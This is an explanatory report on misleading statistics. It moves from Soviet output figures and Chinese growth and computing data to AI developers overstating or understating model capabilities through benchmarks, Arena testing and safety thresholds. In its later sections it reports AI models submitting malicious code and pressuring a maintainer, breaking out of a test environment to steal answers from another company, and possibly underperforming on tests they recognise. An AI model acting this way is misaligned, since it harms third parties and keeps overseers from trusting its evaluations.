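Over the next five years, cloth output rises from 1,000 bolts to 1,100 and motor output from 5 to 20. The official total goes from 2,500 rubles to 7,100, a rise of 184 percent. Valuing both goods at their 1935 prices gives a rise of 107 percent. If mass production later halves the price of a motor, using that lower price for both years gives a rise of 68 percent. All three calculations use the same honest counts of cloth and motors.

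The planners saw part of the problem and told factories to convert new prices to the 1926/27 level. Factories chose conversions that lowered their prices as little as possible. When planners noticed, they could not correct the results, because their superiors had forbidden them to reduce claims already made in public.

This hidden inflation looks small in any single year. In the following example, true output grows by 4 percent a year and hidden inflation adds 3 percent.

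| Years | True output (start = 1) | Reported output (start = 1) | Reported output as a multiple of true output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

The real distortion was at least this large. Harrison estimates that hidden inflation in Soviet industry totaled 150 to 200 percent from 1928 to 1955, or roughly 3.5 to 4 percent a year.

When prices fell, the same method could understate growth. Official figures show machinery output rising tenfold between 1928 and 1937, but Harrison's calculation from the most careful Western study gives a thirteenfold rise. Official figures put weapons output in 1944 at 3.1 times its 1940 level, while an independent estimate puts it at 3.9 times. Mass production had made weapons cheaper during the war, so new models entered the statistics at low prices and added too little to measured output.

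Soviet leaders also suppressed figures they disliked. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* mentions that the state executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because of its unsatisfactory findings. In the mid-1970s the government stopped publishing infant mortality figures, which had been rising. An unpublished series often indicates bad news, but not always. The Soviet Union published almost no figures on its gold production, and these would have been useful to foreign buyers and governments whatever they showed.

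### Rebuilding the accounts

The American economist Abram Bergson and his colleagues built their own accounts of the Soviet economy, and the CIA continued the work. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren describes a laborious search through Soviet handbooks, economic journals and newspapers. The analysts treated most counts of physical goods as roughly usable, because the planners needed them to run the economy. They rejected the official totals and combined the counts using their own weights.

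They could not use Soviet prices as weights, because taxes and subsidies distorted those prices, which also left out much of the cost of land and capital. Bergson therefore estimated the resource cost of making each kind of product. The choice of year for these costs made a large difference, as it did with the cloth and motors. *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985* (Harrison 1998) finds that total output grew only about three quarters as fast when weighted by 1982 costs as when weighted by 1937 costs.

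Economists at HSE University in Moscow note that the physical counts also work better for coal and oil than for complex products. A ton of coal in 1950 was much like a ton in 1930, but a 1950 tractor might be twice as powerful as a 1930 one. One Western study of machinery used only 23 products and missed many such improvements. Another used 191, and counted a tractor with twice the weight and power as two old ones. It found faster growth, and Harrison thinks it was more accurate. He criticises scholars who assumed that the lowest estimate of Soviet growth must be the most reliable.

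The CIA also checked claims about places it couldn't visit. In the mid-1950s the Soviet government ploughed up an enormous area of new farmland. According to Noren, CIA analysts compared the soil and climate with those of Canada's wheat belt and studied 16 years of harvests from similar Soviet regions. They concluded that yields would average little more than half what official statements implied.

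### How far apart the estimates were

In 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published their own estimate in the Soviet magazine *Novy Mir*. The table compares it with the official and Western figures. The official measure of national income left out many services, so the figures don't cover exactly the same things.

| Source | Growth of output, 1928–85 | Average per year |
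|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | About 90-fold | 8.2% |
| Western estimate, using CIA figures for later decades | About 10-fold | 4.2% |
| Khanin and Selyunin | Between 6- and 7-fold | 3.3% |

*Soviet Economic Growth* (Ofer 1988) gives the Western rate. Over 57 years, a difference of less than one percentage point a year produces tenfold rather than sevenfold growth. Most of this disagreement concerns the years before 1950. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002) reports that the CIA's latest estimate and Khanin's both give 3.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1987, though Khanin finds a much sharper slowdown in the early 1980s.

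Even the official figures showed the slowdown. If hidden inflation adds 3 points to reported growth every year, a fall in true growth from 5 percent to 2 appears as a fall from about 8 to 5. The official growth rates are badly wrong, but analysts who have nothing else can still use them to see changes in growth, as long as the bias stays constant.

### The price of Soviet weapons

Analysts estimating military spending also had to work out what weapons cost inside a secretive state. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* put defence at less than 8 percent of Soviet output. In 1976 the agency raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 percent. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) puts spending at 40 to 45 billion rubles in 1970 and 52 to 57 billion in 1976.

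The CIA had learned that Soviet factories charged far more for weapons than it had assumed, not that the army had twice as many tanks. If a tank costs 200,000 rubles instead of 100,000, the army is no stronger, but the burden on the economy is heavier and the arms factories are less efficient. Some critics suspected that the agency had also underestimated how many weapons there were or how well they worked. The new prices alone couldn't show whether those critics were right.

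The estimates kept rising. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency later put the military share of the Soviet economy at 12 to 14 percent in the early 1970s and 15 to 17 percent in the early 1980s. The same report dated a slowdown in military spending to 1974, but the share could still rise because the economy had slowed too.

### Did the CIA overestimate the Soviet economy?

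Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in 1990 that the United States had hugely overestimated both the size of the Soviet economy and its growth for 40 years. In his view, this had exaggerated the Soviet threat and led to wasteful military spending. Khanin has made the narrower argument that the CIA's method exaggerated growth, and repeated it in *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?*

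The CIA's growth estimates have held up fairly well. They agree with Khanin's for the period after 1950, and the agency reported the slowdown early. Noren writes that it put growth at only 2.5 percent in 1963 and held a press conference about it, where journalists seemed more interested in why the agency was publicising the figure than in the figure itself. In 1954 CIA analysts projected growth of 4.2 or 5.2 percent a year up to 1975, and the agency later estimated that it had been 5.1 percent. This is a weak test, because both numbers came from the CIA.

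Economists from outside the government, asked by the House intelligence committee to review the CIA's work, reached a similar verdict in 1991. A study on the CIA's website quotes their finding that most reports from 1979 to 1988 were "accurate, illuminating, and timely", though the agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion. They also found flaws in the agency's methods, especially its comparison of the Soviet economy with the American one.

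Estimates of the Soviet economy's size relative to America's were much less reliable than estimates of its growth. Harrison lists estimates of Soviet income per person in the late 1980s that range from 12 to 57 percent of the American level. Differences in dates and currencies explain only a small part of this range. Economists had to decide how much less a Soviet refrigerator was worth than an American one, and how much to deduct if customers had to queue for it or couldn't buy it at all. Moynihan's criticism is therefore stronger on the economy's size than on its growth.

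### Checking growth from space

Satellite images of lights at night provide an independent check on official growth figures. People use more light at night as they become richer, so Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, used changes in night lights to predict economic growth. For countries with poor national accounts, they recommend giving this prediction and the official figure roughly equal weight. If a government reports 8 percent growth and the prediction from night lights is 4 percent, the best estimate is about 6 percent. Night lights measure some activity badly, so they can't simply replace the official figure.

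Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared nighttime lights with reported economic growth in democracies and autocracies. If a 10 percent increase in lights typically accompanies 3 percent reported growth in a democracy but 4 percent in an autocracy, the autocracy may be exaggerating. Martinez found this pattern and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so an autocracy that grew by 4 percent would report about 5.4 percent.

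In a 2018 version of the study, Martinez tested whether autocracies might use light differently, for example because they have more heavy industry or are still connecting villages to the grid. Differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices did not explain the result. The gap was also larger when governments had more to gain by exaggerating, such as before elections or in years of low growth. This is good evidence that autocracies exaggerate on average, but it doesn't show how much any particular government does.

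Democratic governments may also overstate growth. Using the same kind of data, Chan and co-authors found that they did, and that an overstatement of about 1 percent came before a 0.5 percent rise in support for the party in power.

### Chinese growth figures

Chinese leaders have also doubted their country's official statistics. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, said in 2007 that he preferred to judge the economy of Liaoning, the province he then ran, by its electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Liaoning admitted in 2017 that local officials had faked its public revenue figures from 2011 to 2014.

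Local officials in China gain promotion by meeting targets for growth and investment, which gives them a reason to inflate their figures. The National Bureau of Statistics has long reduced those figures before calculating the national total. In 2019 Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song used tax records to show that these corrections were about right until 2008 but too small afterwards. They estimated that true growth was nearly 2 percentage points a year below the official rate in the years up to 2016.

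Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017. They used night lights to weight various Chinese economic indicators, which they combined into an estimate of growth. The results were consistent with true growth above the official rate and did not support claims that the economy had collapsed in late 2015.

Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu estimated real growth in consumption from household budgets, using the fact that families spend a smaller share of their money on food as they become richer. Official figures appeared to understate this growth in the 1990s and overstate it in the 2000s, making the economy look steadier than it was.

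The tax study gives the most direct evidence that local officials inflated industrial output, although tax evasion can also make output look lower than it is. Night lights are better at detecting a collapse than a gap of one or two percentage points. None of these results justifies subtracting a fixed amount from every Chinese growth figure.

### Computing power and AI use

Chinese government bodies also publish statistics on computing and AI. The figures below come from the industry ministry, the statistics bureau, the National Data Administration and the official internet information centre.

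| Official figure | What outsiders can check | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 788 exaflops of "intelligent" computing capacity, June 2025 | Buildings, electricity, chip purchases | How much is in use |
| 10.85 million standard data-centre racks, June 2025 | Buildings, electricity | How full the racks are |
| 451 billion chips made in 2024 | Factories, imported machinery | How many are suitable for AI |
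| More than 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) processed a day, June 2025 | Little without company records | How useful the text was |
| 515 million users of generative AI, June 2025 | Independent surveys, app data | How often people use it |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. AI chips can do many more calculations a second with less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip is rated at 19.5 trillion a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 312 trillion with the 16-bit numbers common in AI. The 788-exaflop figure is for 16-bit numbers and equals the rated speed of about 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

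Another official figure for intelligent computing capacity at the end of 2024 was only 90 exaflops, apparently measured using 32-bit numbers. Anyone who compared the two figures directly would think that capacity had grown almost ninefold in six months. As with the Soviet motors, a change in how officials count can exaggerate growth even if every chip exists.

Electricity use provides a rough check. The Chinese authorities define a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts of capacity, so 10.85 million racks would use nearly 240 terawatt-hours in a year if they ran at full power. The International Energy Agency's figures imply that Chinese data centres used about 100 terawatt-hours in 2024. The gap shows that capacity is a poor measure of use. It doesn't show that officials invented any racks, because there were fewer racks in 2024 and servers rarely run at full power. *MIT Technology Review* reported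 in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle.

The chip count is less useful for judging AI, because a cheap chip for a washing machine counts as much as an advanced processor. If a new model writes three times as much text to answer the same question, the token count triples without anyone getting more answers. Soviet factories similarly had little reason to save effort or materials when planners rewarded them for gross output.

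Adoption is even easier to define in a way that suits a plan. In August 2025 China's government set adoption targets for AI agents and "intelligent" devices of 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials who have to report progress benefit from counting a phone with one AI feature, or a company that bought a chatbot and never used it. Harrison uses Goodhart's law to explain what happened to Soviet production statistics. When people's rewards depend on an indicator, they change their behaviour in ways that distort it.

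Contracts and bank records document investment, but officials can relabel it as AI investment. A city that builds an ordinary data centre may call it an AI centre if this brings central government support, cheap land or recognition for following national policy. Its officials benefit when the building opens, whether or not it attracts customers. They might also delay announcing some capacity if they expect Beijing to raise their target each year.

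Spending is also an unreliable measure of computing power because the price of a calculation keeps falling. If that price fell by 30 percent a year, a country that spent the same amount each year could buy 43 percent more calculations each year, but its investment figures would show no growth. Soviet statistics similarly undercounted weapons when their prices fell.

Public statistics omit some computing. China has largely stopped submitting its newest supercomputers to the TOP500, an international ranking of the fastest machines, although foreign experts believe it has built some that would rank near the top. It may want to avoid drawing attention to chips that the United States is trying to restrict. Official totals probably leave out military computing too, so a total that overstates the capacity companies can use could still omit machines that matter to a rival.

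Analysts can reduce these problems by applying Bergson's method to chips, counting them by type and choosing their own weights. Suppose a province reports 10 exaflops, but 4 exist only in plans and 2 come from old chips that are too slow for large models. If customers use half of the remaining 4, only 2 exaflops are doing useful AI work. An investor estimating demand should use 2, while a foreign government estimating what the province could do in a crisis should use 4, because the idle chips can be switched on.

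## Why developers overstate what their models can do

Investors, customers and job applicants all reward AI companies for impressive claims, often before anyone can tell how well a model works.

### What an impressive claim can earn

Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that AI is enormously expensive and that the spending pays off only if people adopt it in every part of their lives. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. For a company worth a trillion dollars, a claim that raises its value by 1 percent is worth $10 billion to shareholders, whether or not the claim is true. A claim can also help make itself true, because a developer that raises money on a promise can spend it on the chips and researchers needed to keep that promise.

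Customers will pay more for a model they think is better. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, and told buyers that it would still cost them less per task (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Buyers could check that claim within weeks by trying the model on their own work. Investors are easier to mislead because they are paying for profits many years away.

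Overstating what its models can do can help a company recruit researchers, who like to work on the best models but can't see its unreleased ones before they join. Officials are also more likely to consult a company that seems to lead the field, which gives it a say in rules that its competitors will have to follow. Prosecutors can punish false claims to investors, but a developer can mislead people without saying anything false.

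### How accurate scores can mislead

The simplest way to overstate a model's abilities is to choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models have the same average score over 20 benchmarks but typically differ by about 5 points, in either direction, on any one of them. If a developer publishes only the five results that most favor its model, that model will appear to lead by about 6 points. A developer can also choose the test conditions, as Moonshot did when it compared Kimi K3 with a rival whose safeguards were on.

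A developer can report the best of several attempts. A model that solves a problem in 30 percent of its attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 83 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. The 83 percent figure matters to someone who can keep trying until an attack works, but a customer who uses the first answer will get a correct one only 30 percent of the time. If the headline is only that the model "solved" the problem, readers can't tell which rate it reflects.

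Testing newer models with more compute than older ones can make progress look faster than it is. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* compared models on a simulated network attack. The strongest models were still improving at 100 million tokens, the highest limit, while the older GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 received only 10 million. The institute plotted progress against tokens used, so readers can compare models at the same number of tokens. A developer that published only the final scores would credit its new model with gains that came partly from the extra tokens.

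### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. A lead of 38 points means voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 55 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and then published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

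To measure the advantage, they secretly entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 under one label and 1,069 under the other, with four other models in between. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like strong candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points or more, so chance could explain all of the 17-point gap and perhaps much of the 38-point gap.

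With margins like these, chance typically moves a score by about 10 points, so if a developer tests 27 equally good versions, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their result depends on how much they assumed the versions differ. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

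Arena replied that any developer could test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Both sides had interests at stake, since eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena needs large developers to keep supplying theirs.

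Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove real differences in how well each version suits Arena's voters. If the 27 versions truly differ by about as much as chance moves their scores, the winner will first score about 28 points above the average version, and about 14 points above it after a retest. The remaining 14 points reflect what Arena's voters like, which may not be what a customer needs.

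A special version of Meta's Llama 4 came second on the LMArena leaderboard with long, lively answers full of emojis, while the version Meta released to the public was more concise (Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). Meta had labelled the special version "experimental", but many users assumed it was the same model.

Private tests also give developers visitors' requests to train on. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model on equal amounts of data but varied the share that came from Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would think. But it does show that training on questions like those in a test can double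 a score without making the model much better at other work. A developer that trained on the actual test questions could gain even more.

Arena has changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, scores based on votes from before a model's release now count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants an early place on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time, but developers may still test many versions, and Arena shows the results of unreleased ones only to the developer. Readers therefore still can't tell whether a winning model was the only version tested or the best of 27.

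### Staged demonstrations and dated promises

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about them in real time. Google had actually given the model still images and written prompts, then added a voice-over. The model produced the answers, though Google shortened them, so the video exaggerated its speed and ease of use more than its knowledge. A demonstration becomes fraudulent when people or another company's model secretly perform the task.

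Forecasts are harder to call false. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, but the company did not start even a small service until 2025. A forecast sounds more reliable when a company presents it as a plan, because people expect companies to control their own plans. A developer controls when it orders chips or starts a project but not whether the research succeeds, so a listener should treat the promised spending and the promised capability as separate claims.

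### Optimism without deceit

People who make inflated forecasts may believe them, because investors can end up selecting overly optimistic founders even when every founder is honest. Suppose 100 founders are working on a problem that will take five years to solve, and their honest guesses are spread evenly between two and eight years, so the average guess is correct. If investors fund the ten founders with the shortest estimates, the funded companies will expect to finish in 2.3 years on average, less than half the true time.

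The same selection can continue inside a company, because people who share the founder's optimism are more likely to apply to work there. Penalties for lying would not correct the resulting forecasts. Learning that a founder has invested his own savings doesn't help much either, since this shows only that he believes what he says. Internal documents are more useful for detecting deliberate overstatement. If a company tells investors that a product will take two years but plans its own budget around five, it probably doesn't believe its public forecast.

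### Are warnings of danger advertising?

A developer that calls its model dangerous is also calling it capable. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent text, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive material. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its fears look excessive in hindsight, but they may have been sincere.

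Critics revived the charge in 2026, when the companies had much more money at stake. Serazio argues that anyone who believes AI could destroy civilisation will easily believe it can handle office email. He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends them to. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise says that stories of AI agents escaping generate press and impress potential investors. The timing has encouraged such suspicions. Within two weeks around the start of June, OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for stock market listings, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

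Some of the accusers are competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*), although his own company issues similar warnings. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European developer Domyn, went further in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026). He said that AI had stopped improving, and that talk of doom props up the American companies' valuations and buys them time to build something that matches their hype. He cited his years of building AI systems, but he also sells a competing product. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude less than two months later, is strong evidence against a plateau. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears come from private tests and from models Sharka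 has never seen, but outsiders can't check that either.

A stronger reply is that warnings can hurt the company that issues them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its two most powerful models. This took both models offline three days after their launch, and the government didn't lift the order until 30 June (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. The order against Anthropic followed a disputed report that users could get around the models' safeguards, so the company's warnings weren't the only cause, though they may have made officials more alarmed. If a company calls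 its product dangerous, anyone harmed by it can also quote that warning in a lawsuit. However, these harms are uncertain and come later, while the publicity is immediate, so a company might still accept the risk.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is good evidence that he meant it, and is hard to explain as a way to sell Claude. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, because a company that attracts people who expect AI to become very powerful will also employ many who fear it.

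Real incidents have confirmed some of the less extreme warnings. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The testers had switched off the model's hacking safeguards, and the institute says no harm resulted. This supports claims that AI agents can behave dangerously with internet access, but not forecasts of human extinction.

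### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally because of its large increase in capabilities. The company reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had turned some of them into working attacks without human help. Selected partners would use the model to fix flaws in important software. Willison, a programmer who was not one of the partners, found the security risks credible. He quotes Anthropic's statement that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards.

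Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May a newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which the earlier version could not finish, in 3 of 10 (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Neither network had active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

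Software maintainers reported very different results from Mythos. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that it had found just one flaw in curl, and he called its launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April, and Mythos had found 271 of them, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post points out that curl has fewer features for hackers to attack than a browser, and that other AI tools had already scanned it thoroughly. The number of new flaws a model finds depends on how many are left to find as well as on the model's ability.

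AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security system, argued that much cheaper models could do similar work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or inexpensive models the section of code containing one of the best-known flaws Anthropic had found. All eight spotted it. But when AISLE later showed six models a repaired version of the code three times each, only one recognised it as safe every time. If a program has 10,000 sections and one flaw, a model that raises a false alarm on half of the safe sections will produce about 5,000 useless reports. Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether the models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

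The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing two of the flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. On ExploitBench, Mythos gained full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so with one or two. But GPT-5.5 was already public, cost less and performed about as well as Mythos on more general hacking tasks. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance in finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but not the broader impression that Mythos was far ahead at every kind of hacking.

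Anthropic released Fable 5 widely on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. It was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but filters passed risky requests about hacking and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced the same arrangement for their successors in September. Anthropic had said in April that it would wait for safeguards, not for the danger to pass, so the quick release doesn't prove that its warning was false. But the company may have been too confident in those safeguards, as the government's order three days after the release suggests. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the order disproportionate.

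Withholding a model is weak evidence that it is dangerous. A mediocre model would bring in few sales anyway, so a developer that exaggerates its dangers and withholds it may lose less revenue than one that withholds a model that is dangerous. A company short of chips might also limit customers' access and present the limit as caution. Other evidence is better for telling true warnings from inflated ones.

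| Observation | If the warning is true | If it is inflated | What happened with Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers give older models the same task | They usually fail | They do about as well | They failed Semgrep's test, but GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on general hacking |
| Outsiders test the model | They find a large advance | They find a small one | 22 steps of the network attack, against 16 for the next best model |
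| Maintainers check the reported flaws | Many are real and new | Most are trivial or false | 271 fixes in Firefox, one minor flaw in curl |
| The developer releases the model widely | It keeps limits on the dangerous ability | It drops them once the publicity fades | Filters on Fable 5, restricted access to Mythos 5 |
| Similar models become common | Attacks increase unless defenders have prepared | Little changes | Unclear, because defenders had a head start |

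The spread of similar models is a test of a developer's warning, but it can make a true warning look exaggerated. If companies respond to the warning by fixing their software in time, the attacks that would have confirmed it never happen.

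## Why developers understate capability, chips and cost

A developer can gain by calling its model powerful until a law or safety policy attaches expensive duties to that power. These duties apply above a threshold, a level of capability or compute set by a law, agreement or company policy. The developer usually takes the measurements and also pays to meet the duties, so it has a reason to prefer a low result.

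### Thresholds that turn a measurement into a duty

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model is among the most advanced if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the developer bears the burden of proof and may have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

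A developer near the Act's compute threshold gains by undercounting its compute, and one above it gains from poor test results. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 calculations in its main training run and 2 × 10^24 in later training, its model is over the threshold, because the Act counts cumulative compute. If the developer mentioned only the main run, the model would appear to be under the threshold, even though the number given was accurate. Companies that modify someone else's model have a similar reason to undercount. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company can take on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

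AI companies' own safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a "High" ability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a "Critical" ability. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

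A Critical rating can delay a model and make it more expensive. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model called Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delaying parts of the model's development and release while the company strengthened safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring of the company's most capable models adds about 20 percent to the compute they need.

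### Staying below a threshold without lying

The easiest way to get a low score is to stop testing early. Suppose a company's policy requires $30 million of safeguards if a model solves at least 10 of 20 hacking tasks. The model solves 9 with a simple scaffold and would solve 12 with a better one, which would cost $100,000 to build. The developer would pay for the better scaffold if it wanted to advertise the score. But because a score of 10 would trigger the safeguards, it saves $30 million by keeping the simple one, and its report of 9 out of 20 is still accurate.

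This would be harder if the duty also applied to any model that the developer had not shown to be well below the threshold. A model that scored 9 would then cost the developer the same $30 million as one that scored 12.

A developer can also define an ability narrowly for regulators and broadly for customers. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Yet OpenAI did not rate the model High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. The first released model to get that rating was GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because AGI has no agreed test and OpenAI's framework has its own definition of self-improvement.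 OpenAI had also rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, so it wasn't playing down all of the model's abilities.

Late and partial reports have a similar effect. If a company releases a model in March and its test results in June, outsiders can't dispute the results until customers have had the model for three months. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

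Developers can also make a model score below its real ability, and a model that recognises a test might underperform without being told to. Mowshowitz worries that this may have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and scored slightly worse on some biological ones. If he is right, OpenAI would have underestimated the model's ability by mistake rather than deliberately understated it.

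### OpenAI's disputed ratings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, said there was no definitive evidence that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, but OpenAI treated it as High because the company could not rule this out. The Midas Project objected that a High rating also required safeguards against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for extended periods, which the model had not demonstrated.

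OpenAI had judged autonomy from substitute tests and its experts' opinions, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's reply that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought it was clear.

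Neither side could show how long the model could work alone. But OpenAI had applied different standards of proof to the model's hacking ability and its autonomy. It assumed that the model could have the hacking ability because tests couldn't rule it out, but that it lacked the autonomy because tests hadn't demonstrated it. The second assumption meant the company didn't have to add the extra safeguards.

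A more serious dispute followed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a hacking test. Several outside experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Asked about the rating for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High and not Critical, but did not discuss the unreleased model separately.

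The definition can be read to support both views. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, but he conceded that the flaws they used might not have covered every level of severity. One break-in also doesn't show that a model can get into many protected systems. The other condition is harder for OpenAI to dispute, because the models reportedly spent days attacking a real company with methods they seem to have worked out themselves. It is less clear how well protected Hugging Face was.

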